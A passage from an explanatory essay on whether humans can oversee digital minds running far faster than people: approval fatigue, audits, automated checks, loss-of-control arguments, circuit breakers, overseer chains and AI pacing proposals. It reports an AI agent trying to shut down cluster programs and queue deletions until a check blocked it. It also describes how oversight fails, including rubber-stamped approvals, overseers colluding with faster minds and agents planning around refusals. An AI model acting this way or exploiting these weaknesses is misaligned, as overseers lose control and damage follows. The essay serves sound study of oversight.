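- choose the general direction, such as whether to expand abroad, and leave the rest to the mind.

The more detailed the oversight, the smaller the speed gap that makes it impractical.

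### How much of the work a person could follow

A mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human does 24,000 subjective hours of work in a day. A person watching a replay slowed to human pace for eight hours would see 1/3,000 of that work. Three thousand people could watch all of it between them, but none would know what the others had seen.

| | 10× mind | 1,000× mind | 1,000,000× mind |
|---|---|---|---|
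| Subjective hours of work per calendar day | 240 | 24,000 | 24 million |
| Share that one person can follow in eight hours | 1 in 30 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| Time one person has to check each subjective hour | 2 minutes | 1.2 seconds | 0.0012 seconds |

Checking work is often quicker than doing it. If checking is 100 times quicker, 30 people working eight-hour days can check everything a 1,000× mind does around the clock. One person could keep up only if checking were 3,000 times quicker.

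Computer-checked proofs easily meet that standard. The mind writes its proof in a formal language, and a fairly simple program verifies that every step follows from the ones before. A person only has to read the proved statement and its definitions. If the proof took ten subjective years and the statement takes an hour to read, checking is almost 90,000 times faster than doing. A 1,000× mind would finish such a proof every three or four days, which leaves one reader plenty of time. A 1,000,000× mind would finish one about every five minutes, and keeping up would take 34 readers working eight-hour shifts around the clock.

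People can't check most work quickly. A fast mind could draft a new pension law in a few seconds, but people might need months to work out whether it was a good one.

Adding minds increases the amount of work to review, just as adding speed does. If a company runs a thousand 1,000× minds, each reviewer can follow one part in three million of the work, the same share as with a single 1,000,000× mind. If all 8 billion people on Earth spent eight hours a day reviewing, they could follow fewer than three million 1,000× minds. Reviewers may also have to understand how the minds affect each other, and a thousand minds form almost 500,000 pairs. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), the management writer Tom Davenport says he thinks people can keep track of only a small group of today's AI agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", though this is an opinion and not a measurement.

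*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the general limit as a formula:

number of outputs × time to review each one ≤ reviewers' total time

When there is too much to review, people usually hurry instead of stopping. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion can reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. Examiners then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

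Some offices are already close to the limit of what people can oversee. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that these agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

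### Approving each action

People could approve every action a mind took, however fast it ran, if the mind had to wait for approval. But the waiting would waste most of its speed. Suppose a mind takes one action per subjective minute and a person needs ten seconds to approve it. At 1,000×, the mind works for 0.06 seconds and then waits for ten, so its overall speed falls to about 6×. A 1,000,000× mind would also fall to about 6×, and a 10× mind to just under 4×.

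Anyone who wants the speed therefore has a reason to approve requests without checking them, and people already do this with much slower AI systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask permission before running most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't prove they were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

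Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less at stake than people working on their own files, and Anthropic was using the results to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check. People protecting their own work might do better, but they would have to do much better to be a reliable safeguard.

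Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was similar for developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote (61%) and for the rest (67%). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%) than those who reported no such knowledge (43%). Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, which could explain part of this difference, but it remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

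People interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests and skipped review when short of time. The paper warns software companies not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because people may only be approving out of habit or fatigue.

Reading every approval request carefully might not be enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that in 31 of them, the requests showed the command but not what it would do. If a command runs a script, approving one short line approves everything in the script. In 80 of the reports, including a few of those 31, users had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session.

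A more promising approach is to require human approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In a sample of almost a million agent actions, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that about 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a person spent 30 seconds reviewing each one, a 1,000× mind would still run at about 200×, and three people working in shifts could handle the requests. A 1,000,000× mind would run at about 250×.

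This calculation depends on someone or something correctly identifying the irreversible actions. In Anthropic's study, Claude classified the actions. Nearly half of them were in software engineering, where it's unusually easy to restore an earlier version. A series of small, reversible steps can also have an irreversible result. A company could cancel any one order with a supplier and place it again the next day, but if it cancelled all of them, the supplier might go bankrupt.

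### Auditing samples

Auditing doesn't slow a mind down, because the mind doesn't have to wait for the audit. Audits are also a good way to find common faults, however many actions the mind takes. If 1% of a mind's payments are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong payment, whether the mind made ten thousand payments that day or ten billion.

Rare faults are much harder to find. At one action per subjective minute, a 1,000× mind takes 1.44 million actions a day. If one of them is disastrous, a random sample of 300 has about a 0.02% chance of including it. The chance would be about 2% at 10× and 0.00002% at 1,000,000×. Auditors can improve their odds by concentrating on large or unusual payments, but they would still find the disastrous one only after the money had gone.

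Auditors also need complete records and consistent standards. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did. Reviewers' standards may also slip over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%.

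Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were probably getting used to the agents and looking less closely. Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during those months, and the study didn't measure code quality. If the code got better, approving more of it with fewer comments was reasonable.

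The median delay for submissions also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, 13.5 hours is equivalent to about a year and a half.

### Judging results against rules

Software can apply many rules automatically, so this kind of oversight works better at large volumes. A bank's computer can reject any payment above a limit without a person reviewing it. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

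Even a good check misses more dangerous actions when there are more actions to check. If one action in 100,000 were dangerous, a mind running at 1,000× human speed would take about 14 dangerous actions a day, and a check that caught 89% of them would miss one or two. At 1,000,000×, it would miss about 1,600 a day. The check is also an AI model, so people who rely on it must trust one AI system to judge another.

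Ordinary tests may also be too slow for the fastest minds. A one-second test lasts about 17 subjective minutes for a mind running at 1,000× human speed, and 11.6 subjective days for one running at 1,000,000×.

The greater difficulty is writing rules that capture what people want. A proof can show that a program does what its specification requires, but not that the specification was right. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom took passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. They describe the developers as aiming for efficient rather than perfect oversight. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system for adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, 13 of 21 experienced users were worried about subtle bugs getting through review.

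Rules also go out of date. If the owners of a company run by 1,000× minds revised its rules once a month, each set would have to last 83 subjective years. A rule that customers may owe at most $1 million is useful only while the company has roughly the same kind of customers.

### Choosing the general direction

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, but only 3% of its requests to take an action. This may be because plans are wrong more often, but developers' reasons for stepping in also suggest that they care most about the agent's direction. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

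People seem to move towards this kind of oversight as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

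People can intervene effectively because today's agents are slow enough to watch. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a person who looks up after 45 seconds has missed little. In that time, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would do 12.5 subjective hours of work, and one running at 1,000,000 times human speed would do about 17 months' worth.

If the owners of a company gave its digital managers new instructions once a day, a 10× manager would get them every ten subjective days, much as an employee might after a regular meeting. A 1,000× manager would get them every 2.7 subjective years, so the owners would have about as much influence as voters have over a government between elections. A 1,000,000× manager would wait 2,700 subjective years, so the owners' instructions would be like a constitution that had to last that long without amendment.

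Choosing a direction also requires some understanding of the choices. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 users worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems weakens the mental skills that oversight depends on. After a month with 1,000× managers, the owners would be choosing between strategies developed over 83 years of business they hadn't followed. They would probably have to rely on the managers' own summary of the options.

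### How much harm could happen before anyone responds

Even when people judge correctly, their answer can come too late.

| Human response | Subjective time for a 10× mind | For a 1,000× mind | For a 1,000,000× mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a second to press a button | 2.5 seconds | 4 minutes | 2.9 days |
| Ten minutes to read a warning and decide | 1.7 hours | 1 week | 19 years |
| A week for a committee to agree | 10 weeks | 19 years | 19,000 years |

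A subjective week of thinking does no harm by itself. The harm depends on what the mind can do to the world in those ten minutes:

harm before a response = response time × actions per minute × harm per action

If a bank accepts one payment a second from the company, with a limit of $1,000 each, the company's digital manager can send away at most $600,000 in ten minutes, whether it runs at 1,000 or 1,000,000 times human speed. Similarly, a mind that acts through a warehouse robot can lift only as much in ten minutes as the robot can.

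Faster thinking mostly increases the harm a mind can do with each action. A digital manager that experienced ten minutes as a week could work out which 600 payments would be hardest to recover. Faster thinking also increases the number of actions when everything the mind needs is on a computer. A mind rewriting software or negotiating with other fast minds could do a week's work in those ten minutes.

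Some actions do so much damage at once that the speed of thought hardly matters. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down programs across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check blocked the commands. A person who took ten minutes to read a warning might well have been too late, even though Claude was far less than a thousand times faster than a human.

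### The argument from loss of control

The research group AI Impacts has turned the worry about slow responses into a general argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* has four premises:

1. Advances in AI may cause very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
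2. Faster changes leave people less able to control what happens, because people need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people have almost no part in them.
4. If people aren't involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

AI Impacts compares this to stopping a car. A car's stopping distance is how far it travels before the driver reacts plus how far it travels while braking. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes one second to react covers 30 metres before braking, and better brakes can't shorten that distance. Similarly, a switch that turns off a digital mind instantly doesn't help during the ten minutes people spend deciding whether to use it.

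The comparison is apt, but drivers can look ahead and slow down before they reach a hazard. People overseeing digital minds could do the same if they could foresee problems and had some control over how fast the minds ran.

AI Impacts' page lists several ways AI could make things faster. AI systems might act faster than the people they replace, or companies might develop new AI faster than past technologies. AI might also speed up the invention of other things, such as weapons, or the rate at which technology changes society. Only the first requires fast minds, because large numbers of AI researchers working at human speed could produce the others.

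One objection is that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. So far, AI seems to have made one leading company's research perhaps 1.7 times as fast, which is a large effect for such a new technology but far from a thousandfold. The time needed for experiments and construction will also slow progress in many fields. A large speedup is therefore much more likely in software and AI research than in medicine or heavy industry.

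AI Impacts describes several ordinary safety habits that help people stay in control but take time: noticing problems while they are small, correcting course, preparing for dangers in advance, and understanding a situation before responding. Learning from accidents also takes time. The page quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worries that if powerful AI arrives soon after the first serious warning signs, researchers and governments will have little time to act on them.

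MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this premise with a thought experiment in which everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day. People would then have a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and decide what to do about it.

The same scaling gives one waking minute a day for a thousandfold acceleration and 0.06 seconds for a millionfold one. These extremes would apply only if technology itself sped up that much, not just the minds working on it.

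Robert Kennedy said that a 24-hour deadline would have made the Cuban Missile Crisis riskier, which also supports the premise. Nobody can test his judgement, but he took part in the deliberations, and the two sides used the extra days to find a peaceful way out. If the crisis had moved ten times faster, Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet submarine officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

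AI advisers could make each hour of human thought more useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these advisers might help a lot, but that human brains and fixed institutional timetables would still limit good decision-making. They also point out that societies often learn by trial and error over a human lifetime, which would be far too slow.

AI will probably speed up the detection of risks as well as their creation, which AI Impacts lists as a counterargument. But faster detection fully makes up for faster problems only if the response speeds up too. Suppose it takes ten days to notice a problem and seven days for a committee to agree on a response. If AI makes detection ten times faster, the total falls from 17 days to eight. But if the problem also grows ten times faster, it grows as much in those eight days as it used to in 80.

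Committees can respond faster by agreeing beforehand what should happen in an emergency and letting software carry it out. People would still have chosen the response, but they would have to foresee the kind of emergency.

**Would a future without human involvement be bad?** AI Impacts notes that deliberate direction may not have mattered much to civilisation's survival. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, for example, and most people's descendants ended up much better off. If humanity has mostly done well without anyone directing its course, losing the ability to do so would be less alarming.

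This objection has some force, but planners are not the only people who steer an economy. During the Industrial Revolution, people still did the work, bought the products, and went on strike or moved away when conditions were bad enough. Their millions of small decisions pushed the economy towards what they wanted. If fast minds made those decisions instead, that push might disappear.

Even then, the future would be bad only if the fast minds wanted something very different from what people want. If they cared about human welfare and understood it well, people could do well without being involved. The fourth premise therefore depends on what the minds value, which can't be calculated from their speed.

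The argument that humans would struggle to oversee faster events might also have condemned railways and the telegraph. AI Impacts raises this as a reason to doubt that the argument can be used to distinguish dangerous technologies from harmless ones. However, people who received telegraph messages still made decisions at human speed, whereas fast digital minds could make the decisions themselves.

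AI Impacts also suggests that predicting the destruction of humanity requires very strong evidence, because such an event would be extremely rare. The argument's four premises don't provide it, since they are mostly claims about what may or could happen. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only about 6%. The argument better supports the claim that people could lose control of particular companies, markets or weapons for long enough to cause serious damage, which would require only that a fast mind could act before anyone could stop it.

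## What could narrow the gap or make it safer?

People could slow fast minds down, get help to think faster themselves, have other digital minds oversee the fast ones, or settle the most important questions before fast minds exist. Each would help with part of the problem.

### Speed caps and pauses

An operator can slow a digital mind, unlike a human brain, to a tenth of its normal speed by making the computer wait between steps. A law could, for example, cap digital minds at 10× human speed or make operators pause them whenever people needed time to decide something.

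Humans can pause a digital mind's actions or pause the mind itself. Suppose a company's directors need an hour to decide whether their digital manager, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, may sell a factory. If the manager only has to hold off on the sale, it has almost six subjective weeks before they answer, which it could use to plan a way around a refusal. If the operator stops the computer, the manager experiences nothing between the question and the answer.

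A speed cap limits how much each digital mind can do before people respond. But it doesn't reduce the amount of work people have to review, because the owner can replace one 1,000× mind with a hundred 10× minds.

If a subjective hour costs the same at any speed, a speed cap doesn't make the work more expensive for the owner, but it delays some of it considerably. A research problem that needs ten subjective years of unbroken thought takes a calendar year at 10× and less than four days at 1,000×. Owners would therefore be tempted to cheat, and inspectors couldn't catch them just by counting chips, since the same chips can run many slow minds or a few fast ones. Pausing a mind also requires hardware that can stop and resume mid-run, which the analog brain chips built so far can't do.

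### The Flash Crash

Stock exchanges already use automatic pauses to control software that trades faster than people can think. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Twelve days later, staff at the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, published the first official account, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

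Traders were also selling the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the exchange detected that the latest price was about to set off a chain of automatic sell orders, and stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME Group, which owns the exchange, said that trading resumed at 1,056.75 points and the price rose almost 4%, to 1,097, within three minutes.

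CME Group points out that the E-mini and the matching shares had fallen almost in step until the pause began. The E-mini then stopped falling, while the share market, which had no such mechanism, kept dropping steeply. The price might have recovered without the pause, and CME Group has an interest in praising its own software, but this comparison is reasonable evidence that the pause helped. The regulators' staff also thought the market had very briefly run short of buyers, which is the kind of problem a short pause could fix.

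The five-second pause gave trading programs time to send new orders, but gave people hardly any time to think. An advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

Regulators have since made it easier to trigger longer pauses, known as circuit breakers. The SEC's old rules stopped the whole market only if the Dow Jones index fell by at least 10%. TD Ameritrade puts the fall in the Flash Crash at 9%. The current rules use the S&P 500 and compare it with the previous day's close:

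| Trigger | Length of the pause |
|---|---|
| The index falls 7% | 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| The index falls 13% | 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| The index falls 20% | The rest of the day |
| One share stays at the edge of its permitted price range for 15 seconds | Five minutes, for that share only |

Market-wide circuit breakers paused trading for fifteen minutes on each of four days in March 2020, long enough for people to read the news and call their colleagues. In the same pause, a digital trader thinking 1,000 times faster than a human would have more than ten subjective days to plan its next move. To give people an equal chance, the exchange would also have to pause the digital traders' minds, which would probably run on computers it didn't control.

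A circuit breaker can work before anyone understands what has gone wrong. After the market crash of 6 May 2010, the regulators' staff called reconstructing even a few hours of trading "an enormous undertaking". The CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* dates their full findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash. A society running at 1,000× human speed would live through about 400 years in that time.

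### When only one side pauses

The New York Stock Exchange had its own way of slowing trading in a share whose price was moving sharply. Some people said this made the Flash Crash worse, because sellers who didn't want to wait sent their orders to exchanges that hadn't slowed. Others thought it gave buyers time to arrive. The CFTC and SEC staff did not settle the question in their preliminary report.

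US rules also allowed an exchange to stop sending orders to any other exchange that repeatedly took more than a second to respond. Two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca under this rule shortly before the worst of the crash. Fast minds might adopt a similar rule and stop consulting people, who nearly always take longer than a second.

If a company paused its 1,000× minds for two hours while its directors talked, a rival that kept its own 1,000× minds running would gain 83 subjective days. AI companies today face a similar problem with the pace of their research. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

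The obvious solution is a speed cap that binds everyone, and some owners of fast minds might welcome one. Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of an emulation economy, where choices that make sense for each buyer leave buyers as a group worse off. This could happen through an arms race. If one trading firm moves from 1,000× to 8,000× human speed to read the news first, its competitors have to follow. None then has an advantage, but they all pay more for space near the city centre.

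However, a cap that ended this waste could still be far too high for human oversight. The trading firms would be satisfied if everyone went back to 1,000×. A stricter cap would need agreement between governments and be hardest to keep in a war, when a general with a hundred times as long to think could have a decisive advantage.

### AI advisers

People could also keep their present brains and use AI to get more out of each hour of thought. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that developers start building AI systems that check claims in real time, forecast events, advise on policy and teach politicians about important issues. If a company's managers were digital minds running at 1,000 times human speed, an AI adviser running equally fast could follow their work and give the human directors a one-page summary each evening.

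Some evidence suggests that people listen to such systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, a 2023 AI model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But systems this persuasive might also be able to convince people of things that are false.

The directors would have to trust the adviser, because they couldn't check most of what it had read. An adviser might flatter them or favour the managers. One answer is to judge advisers by how well their forecasts match what happens. This works best for short-term questions, since nobody can check a forecast about next year's unemployment until next year, however fast the adviser thinks.

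Even a perfectly honest AI adviser can't do people's thinking for them. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 20 days gathering evidence and 10 days reading it, arguing and voting. The adviser might gather the evidence in minutes, but the committee would still need the other 10 days. Digital minds running at 1,000× human speed would then wait 27 subjective years for a decision instead of 82.

There are good reasons for some of those ten days. A public consultation has to stay open long enough for people to hear about it and work out how a new law would affect them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. People could remove the delay by letting the adviser make the decision, but they would give up the oversight that the adviser was meant to support.

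### Emulations of trusted people

An emulation of a respected judge running at 1,000× could follow other 1,000× minds as they worked. Unlike an AI adviser, it would start with a particular person's memories and values. By 2026, however, timing, cost and fidelity were strong reasons not to rely on emulated overseers.

Emulated humans meant to oversee AI could easily arrive after the most dangerous period, because AI that can do most human work will probably come before anyone can emulate a human brain. Even superintelligent AI couldn't speed up all the laboratory work. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice before trying it on a person. Scanning one human brain within a year might take 16,000 specialised microscopes. With superintelligent help, the whole project might take six months if everything worked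 the first time, but it would more likely take over a year.

At $8,000 per subjective hour, an early emulation would cost far more than a human professional. The 20,000 chips it needed could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. One percent of the world's AI chips in 2027 would be enough for about 50 emulations. These would run at 5× human speed at most, so a 1,000× mind would still be at least 200 times faster than an emulation overseeing it.

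An emulation of the judge might not be accurate, because a scan could show how the judge's neurons connect without showing exactly how those connections change with experience. Small chemical differences can matter a lot, as the effects of antidepressants and lack of sleep show. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might answer questions sensibly for a few minutes and then behave like someone who was drunk or mentally ill. The scan would also kill the judge, so nobody could compare the emulation's later decisions with the original's.

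Supporters of emulated overseers can argue that we understand people's values better than an AI system's. But researchers can examine an AI model's internal workings and test it many times before using it, and a judge who is fair in an ordinary court might not stay fair after a subjective century of watching machines. The case for emulated overseers would be much stronger if governments paused AI development for long enough to build the emulations. Timing would then matter less, and researchers might find programs that reproduced the same person's thinking with less computation.

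### A chain of overseers

A chain of overseers could run at speeds between those of a human and the mind doing the work. A human could oversee a mind running at 8× human speed, which would oversee one at 64×, and so on. The factor of eight is the gap Hanson expects between standard emulation speeds. Nobody has tried such a chain, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

| Member of the chain | Speed | Clock time for a ten-minute decision | Subjective years per calendar year |
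|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1× | 10 minutes | 1 |
| First overseer | 8× | 75 seconds | 8 |
| Second overseer | 64× | 9.4 seconds | 64 |
| Third overseer | 512× | 1.2 seconds | 512 |
| Worker | 4,096× | 0.15 seconds | 4,096 |

Four layers of digital minds cover a gap of about 4,000×. If a human oversaw the worker directly and took ten minutes to respond to a problem, the worker would have four subjective weeks to make it worse. The third overseer could respond in 1.2 seconds, which would give the worker only 80 subjective minutes.

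If cost is proportional to speed, the three overseers in the chain would together cost only 14% as much as the worker. However, the human would learn no more about the work than before, because each day's work would still have to fit into a report that a person could read. The human would have to rely on the overseers' judgement about what to include.

Errors could build up along the chain. Suppose the worker starts to do something that only the human has the authority to forbid. The third overseer has to notice it, the other two have to take the report seriously and pass it on, and the human has to act. If each of these four steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the human stops the problem only 66% of the time. Even at 99% per step, 4% of such problems would continue. Instructions could also change on their way down the chain, as each overseer interprets what the slower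 one meant.

A second, separate chain would raise the success rate from 66% to 88% if the two chains made different mistakes. It would help much less if all the overseers were copies of one mind, because they might all miss the same problem.

An overseer might also become more loyal to the faster minds it works with than to the slower one it reports to. The three overseers together experience 584 subjective years per calendar year. If each had a 0.1% chance per subjective year of changing sides, the chance of at least one doing so within a calendar year would be 44%, and one would be enough to keep the human from learning of a problem. Using copies of one trusted mind might not prevent this, since Hanson expects copies of the same person to favour each other so strongly that an emulation society would need strict rules against it.

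Hanson describes two practices that could help. The first is to use short-lived copies as auditors and police, though they have little time to learn how the business works. The second is to occasionally place minds in simulations that they can't tell apart from reality. An overseer invited to join a conspiracy would then have a reason to refuse, because it would suspect a test. This would fail if the overseer learned to recognise the simulations, and a faster mind might help it do that.

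### Deciding in advance

A market circuit breaker works quickly because people decided its rule in advance. They argued for months about how far prices should fall before trading stops, and now a computer applies their answer in a fraction of a second. People could prepare for many other decisions this way, but they don't have time to prepare for everything.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest leaving a problem until later if AI will be able to help with it before it becomes urgent. For example, there's limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon make the search much faster. They would also mostly put off the question of how to govern nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late, but they want a few people to become experts in it.

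One proposal is to prepare now for problems that could arrive before AI is able to solve them. For example, someone might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. More capable AI couldn't easily undo this later, because the people who had seized power would control that AI too.

Other problems may arrive late but have solutions that are available only early:

- **Precedents:** Countries are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and may make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
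- **Slow preparation:** Treaties take years to negotiate, officials hold their posts for years, and people need time to learn enough to make good decisions.
- **Not knowing who will win:** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.

It would also help to agree on when the emergency begins. If AI takes over research gradually, no single month may seem alarming enough for governments to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a trigger beforehand, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers.

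Making decisions in advance depends on foresight, which people often lack. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the next century would have missed many of its biggest challenges. Still, people can agree on how to make a decision without knowing what it will be about. An exchange can stop trading even if no one knows why prices are falling. Similarly, a law could require a human vote and a year's delay before any irreversible decision about land or weapons.

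The other danger is that people make a bad rule and can't get rid of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI might enforce treaties so reliably that a treaty would continue even after both sides regretted it. Expiry dates would help, though a rule that lasted ten calendar years would last 10,000 subjective years for a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's.

### The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

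Several proposals made in 2026 would slow the development of more capable AI but wouldn't limit how fast an existing AI system thinks. *How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, defines "pacing" as controlling when developers create AI above a certain level of ability. A company could follow such a rule and still move its current model to chips that ran it ten times faster.

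Slowing or restricting AI development could give people more time to build advisers, test overseers and negotiate rules. Amodei argued in September 2026 that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. Ord lists several ways to restrict AI that improves AI: careful monitoring, keeping meaningful human control, limiting how much capability can rise each month, forcing pauses at certain levels of capability, and banning some methods.

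Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mostly to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's competitors can keep training their own models during the delay.

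The company's other step is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei calls such a wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to every new frontier model, but it is still fairly small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two.

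Critics want a much greater slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic has offered to slow down to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's second essay on pacing a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That's far longer than the United States' lead over China, so such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Amodei replies that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits of AI.

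A company can also end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of occasional decisions to slow down.

A law could make delays binding. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's proposed principles for AI legislation. They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

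OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz. But an agreement between US companies wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest speeding up some AI progress now. If researchers found more of the possible software improvements while people still did most of the work, fewer would be left for AI to find in a sudden burst later. Society would also have longer to get used to AI and benefit from its advice. But this could backfire if it brought dangerous AI closer without making the later burst much slower.
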